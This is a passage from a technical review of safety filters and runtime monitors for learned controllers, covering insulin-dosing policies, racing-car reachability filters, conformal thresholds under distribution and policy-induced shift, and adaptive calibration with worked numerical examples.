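Each of the eight algorithms produced nine policies, one for each combination of three age groups and three treatment types. The test used nine unseen patients from each age group. No algorithm met both safety requirements on average for these patients (over 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5). For all but one algorithm, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than for the training patients. According to an appendix, the results for the training patients also came from seven-day runs, so run length probably does not explain this gap.

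The predictor adapts to new patients by combining several learned models of glucose and refitting their weights to each patient's recent readings. The margin stays at 10 mg/dL for everyone, which makes sense only if refitting keeps errors about as small in new patients as in familiar ones.

The table summarises what the filter achieved. The unfiltered results follow from subtracting the published gains, and all figures are averages over patients.

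| Treatment | Average gain in time in range | Algorithms meeting both requirements, unfiltered | Filtered | Algorithms with less stable glucose after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 4.5 points | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| Type 2, pump | 7.8 points | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 |
| Type 2, no pump | 4.4 points | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 |

The best result came from the PPO-Lag algorithm in type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose from 79% to 93%. In patients without a pump, the same algorithm raised time in range by 4 percentage points, but their glucose became more variable. Two other algorithms showed the same pattern.

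The filter could not make up for a bad policy. Even with the filter, PCPO, the algorithm that had failed even on its training patients, kept glucose in range only 35–45% of the time. The filter reweights actions that the policy already proposes, so it can help little if the policy gives good actions almost no probability. The crude rule-based filter could do better in such cases because it overrides the policy.

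These simulation results support filtering as a partial remedy. Ten of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment still failed at least one requirement, and an average over nine patients can hide a poor result for one of them. The simulated patients followed every recommendation unless a built-in safety rule blocked it. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts the filter depends on.

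### A racing car with the wrong grip

For a racing car, the limit is the edge of the track. How close the car can safely get to it depends on speed, the shape of the next bend and tyre grip. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network to estimate this margin for many tracks and many levels of grip. For a state $z$, it approximates

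$$V(z) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\min_{t}\,\big(w_t - |e_t|\big),$$

where $e_t$ is the car's distance from the centre line at time $t$ and $w_t$ is half the width of the track there. The maximum is over the car's possible commands $u$ and the first minimum is over disturbances $d$, such as an unexpected turning force. If $V$ is positive, some sequence of commands can keep the car on the track for the next 12 seconds, whatever the disturbance.

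At each step, the filter checks 129 candidate commands, including the driver's. It discards those that would let $V$ fall too fast towards zero and applies the remaining one closest to the driver's. If none remains, a recovery policy takes over. The network's inputs include the track edges for the next 254 m and an assumed friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0.

Sahin and colleagues trained the network on 27 racing circuits and tested it in simulation on 11 new track shapes. They paired the filter with a driving program they had deliberately tuned so badly that it left the track in every run without the filter. For each condition, the table gives the percentage of 30 runs that left the new tracks.

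| True grip | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter built for a grip of 0.92 only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 43 | 53 | 53 |
| Filter supplied with the true grip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

New track shapes caused no violations and barely changed the car's speed or how often the filter intervened. At a grip of 0.92, the filter intervened in 74.2% of steps and the car averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 74.1% and 13.16 m/s for a filter trained for each test track. Thirty runs without a violation can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent, but the difference from the fixed-grip filter is far too large to be chance.

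Changes in grip were much harder to handle. The filter built for the nominal grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.6 because it classified states as recoverable that no longer were. Sahin and colleagues also deliberately gave the adaptable filter wrong grip values. Errors of up to about 0.10 caused no violations. At a true grip of 0.92, a value 0.20 too low led to violations in 40% of runs, and a value 0.20 too high led to violations in 43%. With errors of 0.30 in either direction, about 90% of runs failed.

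Overestimating grip is dangerous because the filter intervenes too rarely and too late. But underestimating it failed almost as often at a true grip of 0.92, because the filter intervened more and issued commands suited to a slippery road, which could themselves take the car off the track. A larger margin makes a passive alarm more cautious, but inside a control loop it also changes the driving, possibly for the worse. Caution did help on a more slippery surface. At a true grip of 0.72, violations occurred in 73% of runs when the filter assumed 0.92, compared with 17% when it assumed 0.52.

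The filter also worked on a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to leave the marked course, but the car stayed within it in every session, with accelerations close to 1 g. The test counted a violation only if the car's centre of gravity crossed the edge, so a wheel could cross without being counted. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering. The team varied the assumed grip from 0.80 to 1.00 on dry tarmac with an identified grip of 0.92. These values were all within or close to the range where the filter had worked in simulation. The team did not test the car at 0.72 or 1.12, where the first failures had occurred in simulation.

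The adaptable filter doesn't assume a fixed grip, but it needs a measurement of grip instead. The engineers had identified the grip at the test site beforehand. On a public road, the car would have to estimate it to within about 0.1.

### When the margin changes the data behind it

Kwon and colleagues chose their margin by a rule of thumb. An engineer could instead record runs, measure the model's error in each, and use the conformal threshold as the margin. But the new margin changes the controller's actions, which take the machine into different states, where the model's error may be different. This is called policy-induced shift, because the engineer's own update changes the distribution even if the world stays the same.

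*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this turns a perfectly safe system into one that always fails. A robot moves along a line and must not cross an edge at 0. Its distance from the edge is $x$, and the command is $u$. The robot's velocity is $u$ in the model but $-(1+x)u$ in reality, so the model has the direction wrong.

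In the recorded runs, the command is always $-0.3$. The robot moves away from the edge, and every run is safe. The score of a run is the largest gap between modelled and real velocity, which is $(2+x)|u|$. For two-second runs that start at random between 0 and 1, the score stays below about 1.34 in 90% of runs, so the engineer uses 1.34 as the margin. The safety filter then requires

$$u + 0.5x \ge 1.34.$$

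In the model, this pushes the robot away from the edge, but in reality it drives the robot towards the edge at 0.84 units per second or more, and every run crosses it within 1.2 seconds. The model error is at least 2.5 from the start, so the coverage rate falls from 90% to zero. Few engineers would deploy a model with the direction reversed, but the example proves that valid calibration on safe runs can't by itself guarantee that the controller using the result is safe.

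To keep a guarantee, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an offset to the old threshold. Let $S$ be the score of a run under the old controller and $S'$ the score under the new one from the same starting point. If the update can never raise the score by more than $M$, then $S \le q$ implies $S' \le q + M$, and so

$$P(S' \le q + M) \ge P(S \le q).$$

The old threshold $q$ plus the offset $M$ thus covers at least as large a share of new runs as $q$ covered of old ones. This approach raises the threshold to maintain coverage, whereas the total variation bound allowed coverage to fall.

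The offset depends on the size of the update, and the size of the update depends on the offset. Suppose each unit of change in the margin can change the score by at most $\kappa$. The new margin $r'$ must then satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|,$$

where $r$ is the old margin. With $\kappa = 0.3$ and an old margin of 1, a measured threshold of 1.2 requires a new margin of about 1.29. If the measured threshold is 0.8, the margin can come down, but only to about 0.85. The engineer then records new runs and repeats the calculation, and the margins settle close to a stable value if $\kappa$ is below one third and the calibration sets are large.

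If $\kappa$ is 1 or more and the measured threshold exceeds the old margin, the inequality has no solution, because the possible error grows at least as fast as the margin. This happens with the robot on the line, where each extra unit of margin adds at least 2 to the model error, so widening the margin would only make the robot hit the edge sooner. Cherenson and Panagou, who use the same offset for teams of robots, have the team return to its initial conservative margin when no valid update exists. The engineers must already know that this initial margin is safe.

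The method's weak point is the value of $\kappa$, which depends on how sharply the real dynamics respond to states and commands. The method is designed for cases where those dynamics are unknown. Engineers can assume a bound or estimate one from data, but the theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, with a target coverage rate of 90% and $\kappa$ set to 0.3. They collected 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs after each update. A margin calibrated only once covered 67% of runs. Recalibrating after every update covered 87% without the offset and 99.8% with it. All three methods kept the robot safe in every run. The margin is designed for errors in the worst possible direction, so an error that exceeds it is often harmless. The experiment therefore confirms that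 coverage can fall well below the target after an update, but it does not show that the offset prevented any collisions.

### A better driver can make the monitor less effective

Teams also retrain the controller while leaving the monitor alone. The share of crashes the monitor prevents depends on which dangerous situations the controller gets into, so testing the two separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong crash rate. Suppose the controller causes one dangerous situation per kilometre and the monitor prevents 75% of the resulting crashes, which gives 0.25 crashes per kilometre. If retraining halves the number of dangerous situations, the crash rate will halve only if the monitor still prevents 75% of the crashes.

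Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a safety monitor on a car in the CARLA driving simulator. They saved the car's controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. The monitor was a conventional program that tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and braked if the car got too close to one for its speed.

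They first ran each controller without the monitor, then replayed its recorded commands and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. An earlier false alarm would have slowed the car and might have prevented the recorded danger. The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, 2nd → 5th | Crashes prevented by monitor, 2nd → 5th | Crashes per km with monitor, 2nd → 5th |
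|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth controller was clearly safer on its own, but the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often in all four kinds of traffic. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the controller alone caused 26% fewer crashes, while the car with its monitor had 18% more. Reusing the monitor's success rate from the second version would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, averaged over traffic conditions, but the observed rate was 0.174.

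A car can become safer even as its monitor's success rate falls. Suppose a controller causes 80 easy dangers, of which the monitor stops 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it stops 20%. The monitor prevents 76 crashes and 24 happen. If training removes 70 of the easy dangers and changes nothing else, the monitor's success rate drops from 76% to 43%, but crashes also fall from 24 to 17. The car becomes less safe only if training also creates new dangers that the monitor handles badly. With 10 easy dangers and 35 hard ones, the controller causes less than half as many dangers as it did originally, but 29 crashes happen. Something like this must have occurred between the second and fifth versions if the monitor's success rate for each kind of danger stayed the same.

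Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their controllers were very immature, crashing every few kilometres even at best, and all five versions came from one course of training. Their set-up also left out crashes that the monitor's own braking might cause. Even so, a team has to test the controller and monitor together after each retraining, because the monitor's earlier performance was measured with a different controller.

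### Why safe behaviour may generalise less well than skill

Retraining aims to make the controller itself safe, including on tasks it was not trained on. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that learning to be safe on new tasks is harder than learning to perform them, and that better training may not fully close the gap. They reason that the right behaviour changes more sharply from task to task when safety is required than when it is not.

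For example, if a drone is flying to a target and the target moves a little, the direct route also moves a little. But if a forbidden zone lies between the drone and the target, the same small change can switch the best safe route from the left of the zone to the right. A network that has learned from a few targets can interpolate between direct routes more easily than between routes that switch sides.

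The theorem concerns a simpler system, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state, the command and a disturbance:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

A task is a matrix $Q$ that sets how heavily each deviation of the state counts, and a fixed matrix $R$ sets the cost of commands. Each task has a best controller $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ that maximises the expected reward. It also has a controller $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ that maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of limited total size. The Lipschitz constant of each mapping, written Lip, is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Under certain assumptions,

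$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{c^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, and $c$, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. Since $\|A\|$ is in the denominator, the fraction can be as large as we like.

The theorem is informative only for systems that settle very quickly on their own. In one dimension, with $B$ and $R$ equal to 1, the fraction is $1/(6\|A\|)$, which exceeds 1 only if $\|A\|$ is below about 0.17. The proof also requires $\|A\|$ to be below 0.26, so without control the system must lose about three quarters of its deviation at every step. A car that has drifted half a metre to the left does not meet this condition, because it does not drift back by itself. The proof further assumes that all the matrices are symmetric and can be multiplied in any order. Random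 examples that broke these assumptions still gave a higher Lipschitz constant for the safe controller, but they were small simulated systems and do not prove that this holds in general.

The Lipschitz constant is also an imperfect guide to how hard a mapping is to learn, because it measures only the steepest change, and a mapping with one steep spot may be easy to learn elsewhere. Slutzky and colleagues therefore trained networks to imitate safe and unsafe teachers and measured how far the networks' outputs were from the teacher's. For a simulated quadcopter, the errors on familiar targets were small with every teacher, between 0.3 and 0.7. On new targets, the error was 25 with the unsafe teacher, 145 with one that avoided forbidden zones and 194 with one trained to withstand disturbances. The difference was smaller for a language-model agent that handled customer records, where the error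 on new tasks was 17 with the unsafe teacher and 26 with the safe one.

These numbers measure how closely the students copied their teachers, not how often they had accidents. A poor copy of a safe teacher may crash less often than a perfect copy of an unsafe one. All the students learned by imitation, so the results may not carry over to controllers that learn by trial and error. Slutzky and colleagues cite the diabetes study as evidence that safety often fails to generalise, but that study can't separate safety from skill, because keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement.

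If the argument is right, it is a reason to prefer filters that check each command as it is issued. The racing filter's margin depends on the car's state, the track and the grip, so it stays the same when the driver's goal changes. Such a filter does not have to learn a new safe behaviour for every task, although it still needs an accurate model of how the machine moves.

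## Methods that adjust a threshold for new conditions

If engineers can record and label enough runs in the new conditions, they can replace the old threshold with one set from those runs. By the rank argument, 19 cases are enough for a 95% target. Often engineers can't get such runs, because collecting them is too dangerous or the conditions appear only once the machine is in use. Researchers have developed four families of methods for these situations, all of which replace exchangeability with some other assumption.

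### Weighting the calibration cases

Suppose an engineer has 100 calibration cases, 90 from the day and 10 from the night, and the car will now do half its driving at night. The engineer can correct for this by giving each night case more weight. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applied this idea to conformal prediction. The weight $w(x)$ of a case with input $x$ is its likelihood ratio, the probability of $x$ in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. Here the weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a day case and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a night case.

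*A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) gives the rule explicitly. For a new case with input $x$, calibration case $i$ counts for the share

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The new case also has a share, which the rule places at infinity because the case's score is still unknown. The threshold is the lowest score with at least $1-a$ of the total share at or below it. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

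Suppose night scores in the example are always higher than day scores. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest of the 10 night scores. It covers every day case but on average only one night case in 11, so coverage falls to about 55% when half the driving is at night. Weighting gives the 90 day cases as a group and the 10 night cases as a group a total weight of 50 each, which raises the threshold to the second-highest night score. This threshold covers on average 9 night cases in 11 and brings overall coverage back to 91%. The guarantee is still marginal, and coverage at night alone is only 82%.

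Weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequencies of the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a population in which some demographic groups have become more common. Black ice violates this assumption because a car takes much longer to stop on it than on a wet road, yet images of the two get the same weights.

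The old data must also overlap with the new conditions. If the calibration set contains no snow, there are no snow cases to weight more heavily. Lack of overlap is a worse problem with raw images. To estimate the weights, engineers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it has seen equal numbers of both and gives an image an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is the ratio 0.8/0.2, or 4. But a classifier could probably separate rendered satellites from photographs almost perfectly, and then every calibration image would get a weight near zero. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) states that the difficulty of evaluating such ratios, particularly in high dimensions, has held back the practical use of these methods.

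*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimated weights can give less variable results than the true ones. Suppose the calibration set happened to contain 14 night cases instead of the expected 10. With the true weights, night would make up 59% of the weighted total instead of the correct 50%. Weights estimated from the calibration set itself would bring it back to exactly 50%.

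Even with good weights, the threshold depends on fewer cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability and refers to a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For the 100 day and night cases it is 36, so coverage varies between calibration sets roughly as it would with 36 ordinary cases.

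A single large ratio can do less damage than this. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds that use only the largest ratio treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller than it is. The rule of thumb puts its effective size at roughly 80% of its actual size, because so few cases fall in the region. But if a new case falls inside the region and all 100 calibration cases fall outside it, the new case gets 21/(99 + 21), or 17.5%, of the total weight. That weight is placed at infinity, and because it exceeds 10%, there is no finite 90% threshold for that case.

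### Allowing for a shift of limited size

A robust threshold requires no knowledge of what changed, only a limit on how much. The total variation bound says that coverage can fall by at most the distance $\varepsilon$ between the old and new score distributions. An engineer who trusts a value of $\varepsilon$ can therefore aim higher from the start and use the calibration score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

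With an error target of 10% and a distance of 5%, the engineer calibrates the threshold to hold 95% of the time, so that it still holds at least 90% of the time under any shift of that size. The next table shows how the requirements grow for the same error target.

| Assumed distance | Calibrate at | Fewest calibration cases | Rank among 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 91st |
| 2% | 92% | 12 | 93rd |
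| 5% | 95% | 19 | 96th |
| 8% | 98% | 49 | 99th |
| 9% | 99% | 99 | 100th |
| 10% or more | – | no number suffices | – |

The method fails once the shift reaches 10%, because a tenth of all cases could then have arbitrarily high scores and use up the whole error target at any finite threshold. In Dolgov's satellite experiment, the loss of coverage in harsh light implies a distance of at least about 0.75, so no robust threshold with a useful error target could have helped.

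*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated robot arm. The arm had to carry a small box to a target, show it to a human inspector on the way, and move slowly near the inspector. Partway through each run, a network predicted the rest of the motion, and the monitor computed the margin by which the run would meet these requirements. The monitor then subtracted a threshold calibrated on how far past predictions had overestimated this margin. If the result was still positive, the run counted as verified at the 80% level.

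The new conditions moved the square from which the box's starting point was drawn, which had 20 cm sides, by only 1 cm along each axis. Zhao and colleagues estimated the distance between the score distributions at 0.051 for their main method, so they calibrated at 85.1% instead of 80%. With 1,500 calibration runs, that means using the 1,278th smallest score instead of the 1,201st. For two versions of the monitor that are more interpretable, they set the distance at 0.076, and coverage exceeded 80%. In a simpler example, they raised the standard deviation of the noise added to a simulated F-16's altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet. There the main method reached its 80% target only with the robust threshold.

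In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended this work to drone swarms that fly between obstacles. Lowering the drones' reference speed from 6 to 5.9 gave an estimated distance of 0.172 for the requirements on a single drone. This speed change of less than 2% would therefore rule out any finite threshold at a 10% error target. Zhao and colleagues used a 20% target, so they calibrated at 97.2%.

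The study also compared three prediction networks at a 70% coverage target. It assumed a distance of 0.217, so it added an allowance of 21.7 percentage points and calibrated at 91.7%. On 100 test runs, the networks' coverage was 78%, 69% and 87%. The 69% is within chance variation of the target. Without a shift, all three would have been near 92%, so the shift used up almost the whole allowance for the second network. The interpretable versions covered every run with all three networks, so their thresholds were far more cautious than the target required.

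### Where the distance could come from

Zhao and colleagues used 800 runs in each of the two conditions to estimate the robot arm's distance. They did this to validate the method, but an engineer with 800 labelled runs from the new conditions could set a new threshold directly from them.

An engineer who knows exactly what will change can sometimes calculate the distance before the first new run. The arm's two starting squares overlap on 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the distributions of starting points is 9.75%. If nothing else changes, the distance between the distributions of scores can't be larger. This bound is cautious, though. It is nearly twice the main method's estimate, and with a 10% error target it would require at least 399 calibration runs. It also covers only the changes the engineer has thought of.

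If engineers can't estimate the distance between the original and new conditions, they can choose a value for it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that this distance is often not known exactly beforehand and serves as a parameter for making the monitor more robust, as is common in robust control. This is a reasonable way to build in caution, but the resulting claim is "90% coverage if the shift is no larger than 5%", and the 5% limit needs its own evidence.

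Another approach is to shrink the gap between the calibration data and the new conditions before adding a margin. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that the important change follows something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce synthetic motions of other road users, or synthetic prediction errors, for any density. During the drive, the planner calibrates on synthetic data for the density it observes and adds a robust margin for the gap between synthetic and real data. Like the racing filter that needs to know the road's grip, this method depends on the measured quantity capturing what really changed.

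Their margin is based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by at most $\varepsilon$ and a small share $\rho$ of cases to move by any amount. The threshold is the $1-a+\rho$ quantile plus $\varepsilon$. Unlike total variation distance, this measure stays small when something like rounding changes every score slightly. In simulation, their planner had fewer safety violations than one calibrated on a single fixed dataset. The guarantee still depends on choosing $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ large enough.

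A filter can also help in new conditions even when no limit on the shift is stated. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, calibrated a throttle filter for a simulated F-16 on ordinary flights and left the robust enlargement optional. Under the heaviest stress, which included altered aerodynamics, sensor noise and delays, the aircraft kept to its required speed in 19 of 20 flights with the filter and 12 of 20 without it. With a simple limit on how fast the throttle could move, it did so in 15 of 20, but 20 flights per method are too few to distinguish 19 from 15 reliably. The calibration supports a guarantee only for ordinary flights, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift.

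### Adapting the threshold during use

An adaptive threshold needs no limit on the shift, because it changes in response to its own errors. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published the standard rule in 2021. The threshold at step $t$ is the $1-a_t$ quantile of the scores so far, and after each step

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + g\,(a - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $a$ is the target error rate, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. The step size $g$ sets how fast the threshold adjusts. With $a = 0.1$ and $g = 0.005$, each error lowers $a_t$ by 0.0045, which raises the threshold, and each step without an error raises $a_t$ by 0.0005. One error therefore cancels nine steps without one, so $a_t$ has no net change when the error rate is 10%.

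The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

$$a_{T+1} - a_1 = g \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a - \text{err}_t).$$

If $a_t$ falls to 0 or below, the threshold becomes infinite, no error is possible, and $a_t$ rises again. If it reaches 1, the threshold lies below every score, an error is certain, and $a_t$ falls. So $a_t$ always stays between $-g$ and $1+g$, and the sum cannot drift far in either direction. Dividing by $gT$ gives

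$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - a \right| \le \frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1) + g}{gT}.$$

This bound holds for any sequence of scores. With the numbers above and $a_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. The bound is tighter for too many errors, which is the side that matters for safety. By the same argument, the number of errors can exceed 10% of the steps by at most $(a_1+g)/g = 21$, so 1,000 steps contain at most 121 errors.

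Those errors can all occur in a row. Starting from $a_t = 0.1$, there can be 23 consecutive errors before the threshold becomes infinite. A long period without errors allows a longer run. Suppose a car spends 1,000 steps on an empty motorway without an error, so that $a_t$ climbs to 0.6 and the threshold falls. When the car then enters a crowded town, there can be 134 errors in a row, which last 13 seconds at ten steps a second. The error rate over the whole drive is 11.8%, which is within the bound. A larger $g$ shortens these runs but makes the threshold jump. With $g = 0.05$ and $a_t = 0.1$, three errors in a row make it infinite.

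Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive methods guarantee safety only on average over time, not at each moment, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say these methods generally fail to give probabilistic guarantees for control. Even a useless rule can meet a target error rate on average. A threshold that is infinite for nine of every ten steps and below every score on the tenth has a long-run error rate of exactly 10%, although it ignores the data.

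In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) similarly objects that limits on total risk allow short bursts of unsafe driving. The proposed shield divides the remaining risk budget by the number of remaining steps to set a limit for each action, then tightens this limit in dense or quickly changing traffic. Across four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069.

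It is less clear that the budget contributed much. If every action uses no more than the average budget left per step, that average can never fall. The budget then tightens the limit only after an action has used more than allowed, and any other tightening comes from the traffic adjustment. The comparison with an unshielded controller also can't show how much better an adaptive limit is than a fixed one.

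### What counts as feedback

The adaptive rule requires feedback after each step on whether an error occurred. A car that predicts where other vehicles will be in half a second can easily get this feedback by measuring their positions half a second later. A spacecraft's pose estimator never receives the true pose, so the rule can't adjust the threshold.

The rule is hard to apply to alarms because someone has to determine which ones were false. Suppose an engineer wants 5% false alarms but counts every alarm as an error, because nobody labels the frames as safe or dangerous. In a long storm in which every frame is dangerous, the rule would raise the threshold until only 5% of frames triggered an alarm. If the car brakes on an alarm and no crash follows, it can be unclear whether the alarm was false or the braking prevented a crash.

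Using crashes as the feedback would be unacceptable, because the rule needs errors to find the right threshold and each error would be a crash. If the target is one crash in 1,000 trips, $a_1$ equals that target, and $g$ is again 0.005, the first crash lowers $a_t$ to about −0.004. The safety margin becomes infinite, so the car stays parked. Each trip it then skips counts as a success and raises $a_t$ by 0.000005, so after about 800 skipped trips the car starts driving again and the margin slowly shrinks, even though the rule is working correctly. In practice, the feedback has to be something harmless that happens often, such as an error in predicted distance.

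### A monitor that adapts and retrains

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of feedback. Its monitor predicts a car's next five positions and uses them to calculate the car's smallest clearance from any obstacle. It subtracts an adaptive margin from that clearance and raises an alarm if the result is below the safety limit. Five steps later, it compares the predicted clearance with the actual one and updates the margin, using $a = 0.1$ and $g = 0.005$.

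A larger margin makes up for bad predictions by raising more alarms, so Lin and colleagues also retrained the prediction network, which they call incremental learning. They saved the situations with large prediction errors, grouped them into clusters and trained a new network for each cluster. The monitor then used the network that best fitted the current situation, which kept what the original network had learned about familiar situations.

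The tests used two simulated cars. One drove round a corridor using a laser scanner that lost some of its beams or became noisy. The other drove on a race track with up to five other vehicles, although its controller had trained with only one. Each cell of the table gives the monitor's recall for collisions, followed by its precision.

| New condition | Fixed conformal threshold | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive threshold and retraining |
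|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
| Strong laser noise | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Up to five other vehicles | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

Adaptation alone raised recall by 6 or 7 points in two of the conditions but caused many more false alarms. With missing beams, it did not improve recall. Retraining the network closed that gap in recall and also made warnings earlier, from 3.1 to 4.75 steps before the collision, out of a possible 5. Retraining helped even without adaptation. With five other vehicles, it raised the coverage of a fixed threshold from 64% to 83%. *SAFECAST* reported a similar result for robot alarms, finding that improving the score generally helped more than moving the threshold.

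The large gain with missing beams depended on data from crashes. When retraining for that condition, Lin and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to prediction errors in runs with a crash. Engineers could safely collect such runs in a simulator to prepare for sensor faults they expect, but a real car should not crash to learn about a fault on the road.

The long-run bound on excess errors is also weak for short runs. Corridor runs lasted at most 200 steps, and over 200 steps the bound guarantees only 79.5% coverage, against a target of 90%. The published algorithm also checks the current margin against a prediction made five steps earlier, so the bound does not strictly apply to the prediction used to decide whether to raise an alarm now. Measured coverage did stay within the theoretical limits. However, the monitor received perfect information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles,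 so the tests left out much of what goes wrong in fog or glare.

Lin and colleagues also tried robust thresholds. They estimated distances of 0.17 to 0.45 in the new conditions and 0.14 to 0.16 in familiar ones, so the assumption failed everywhere for a 10% error target. In the familiar corridor, the robust threshold covered 41% of cases, while the ordinary threshold covered 92%. This is hard to explain, because a robust threshold is a higher quantile of the same calibration scores and should cover at least as much. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison provides little evidence about robust thresholds.

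### Calibrating on the model's own guesses

When engineers have many new images but no labels, they can treat the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as the true labels and apply the conformal rule to the resulting scores. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, proved a limit on how much coverage image classifiers can lose this way. In their method, a label's score is low when the network rates that label far above all others, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

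The core of the proof is simple. When the guess is right, the pseudo-score equals the true score. Coverage can therefore fall below its target by at most the share of new images that the network gets wrong. That share is unknown without labels, so Siahkali and colleagues bound it using quantities from the old data:

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - a - L_r - L_\gamma\,\rho.$$

$L_r$ is the network's loss on old labelled images, which counts 1 for a wrong answer and a fraction for a right answer given with little confidence. $L_\gamma$ limits how fast the network's preference can change as the image changes, and $\rho$ measures how far the images of each class have moved on average. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.10, $L_\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the guarantee is 60%. The bound assumes that each class is as common as before. It also requires knowing $\rho$, which is the same difficulty as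 with the robust distance.

Pseudo-labels also tend to set the threshold too low, because the network's guess is by definition the label with the lowest score. With this score, a finite threshold produces sets with one label or none, so coverage cannot exceed the network's accuracy. To raise the threshold, Siahkali and colleagues replace the guess with a random label, which usually has a higher score, whenever the network's uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. They choose the cut-off on old labelled data and call the method source-tuned.

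These methods were tested with an 80% coverage target on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs from 10 and 100 classes). The new images had an altered appearance and added noise. The table gives coverage, and its last two columns also give the average number of labels per set in brackets. The last column shows results from calibrating with the true labels.

| Images and noise level | Old threshold | Pseudo-labels | Source-tuned | True labels |
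|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.7 | 72% | 78% | 90% (1.0) | 80% (0.8) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 24% | 33% | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 76% | 70% | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30% | 29% | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75% | 42% | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 86% (24.6) | 80% (17.1) |

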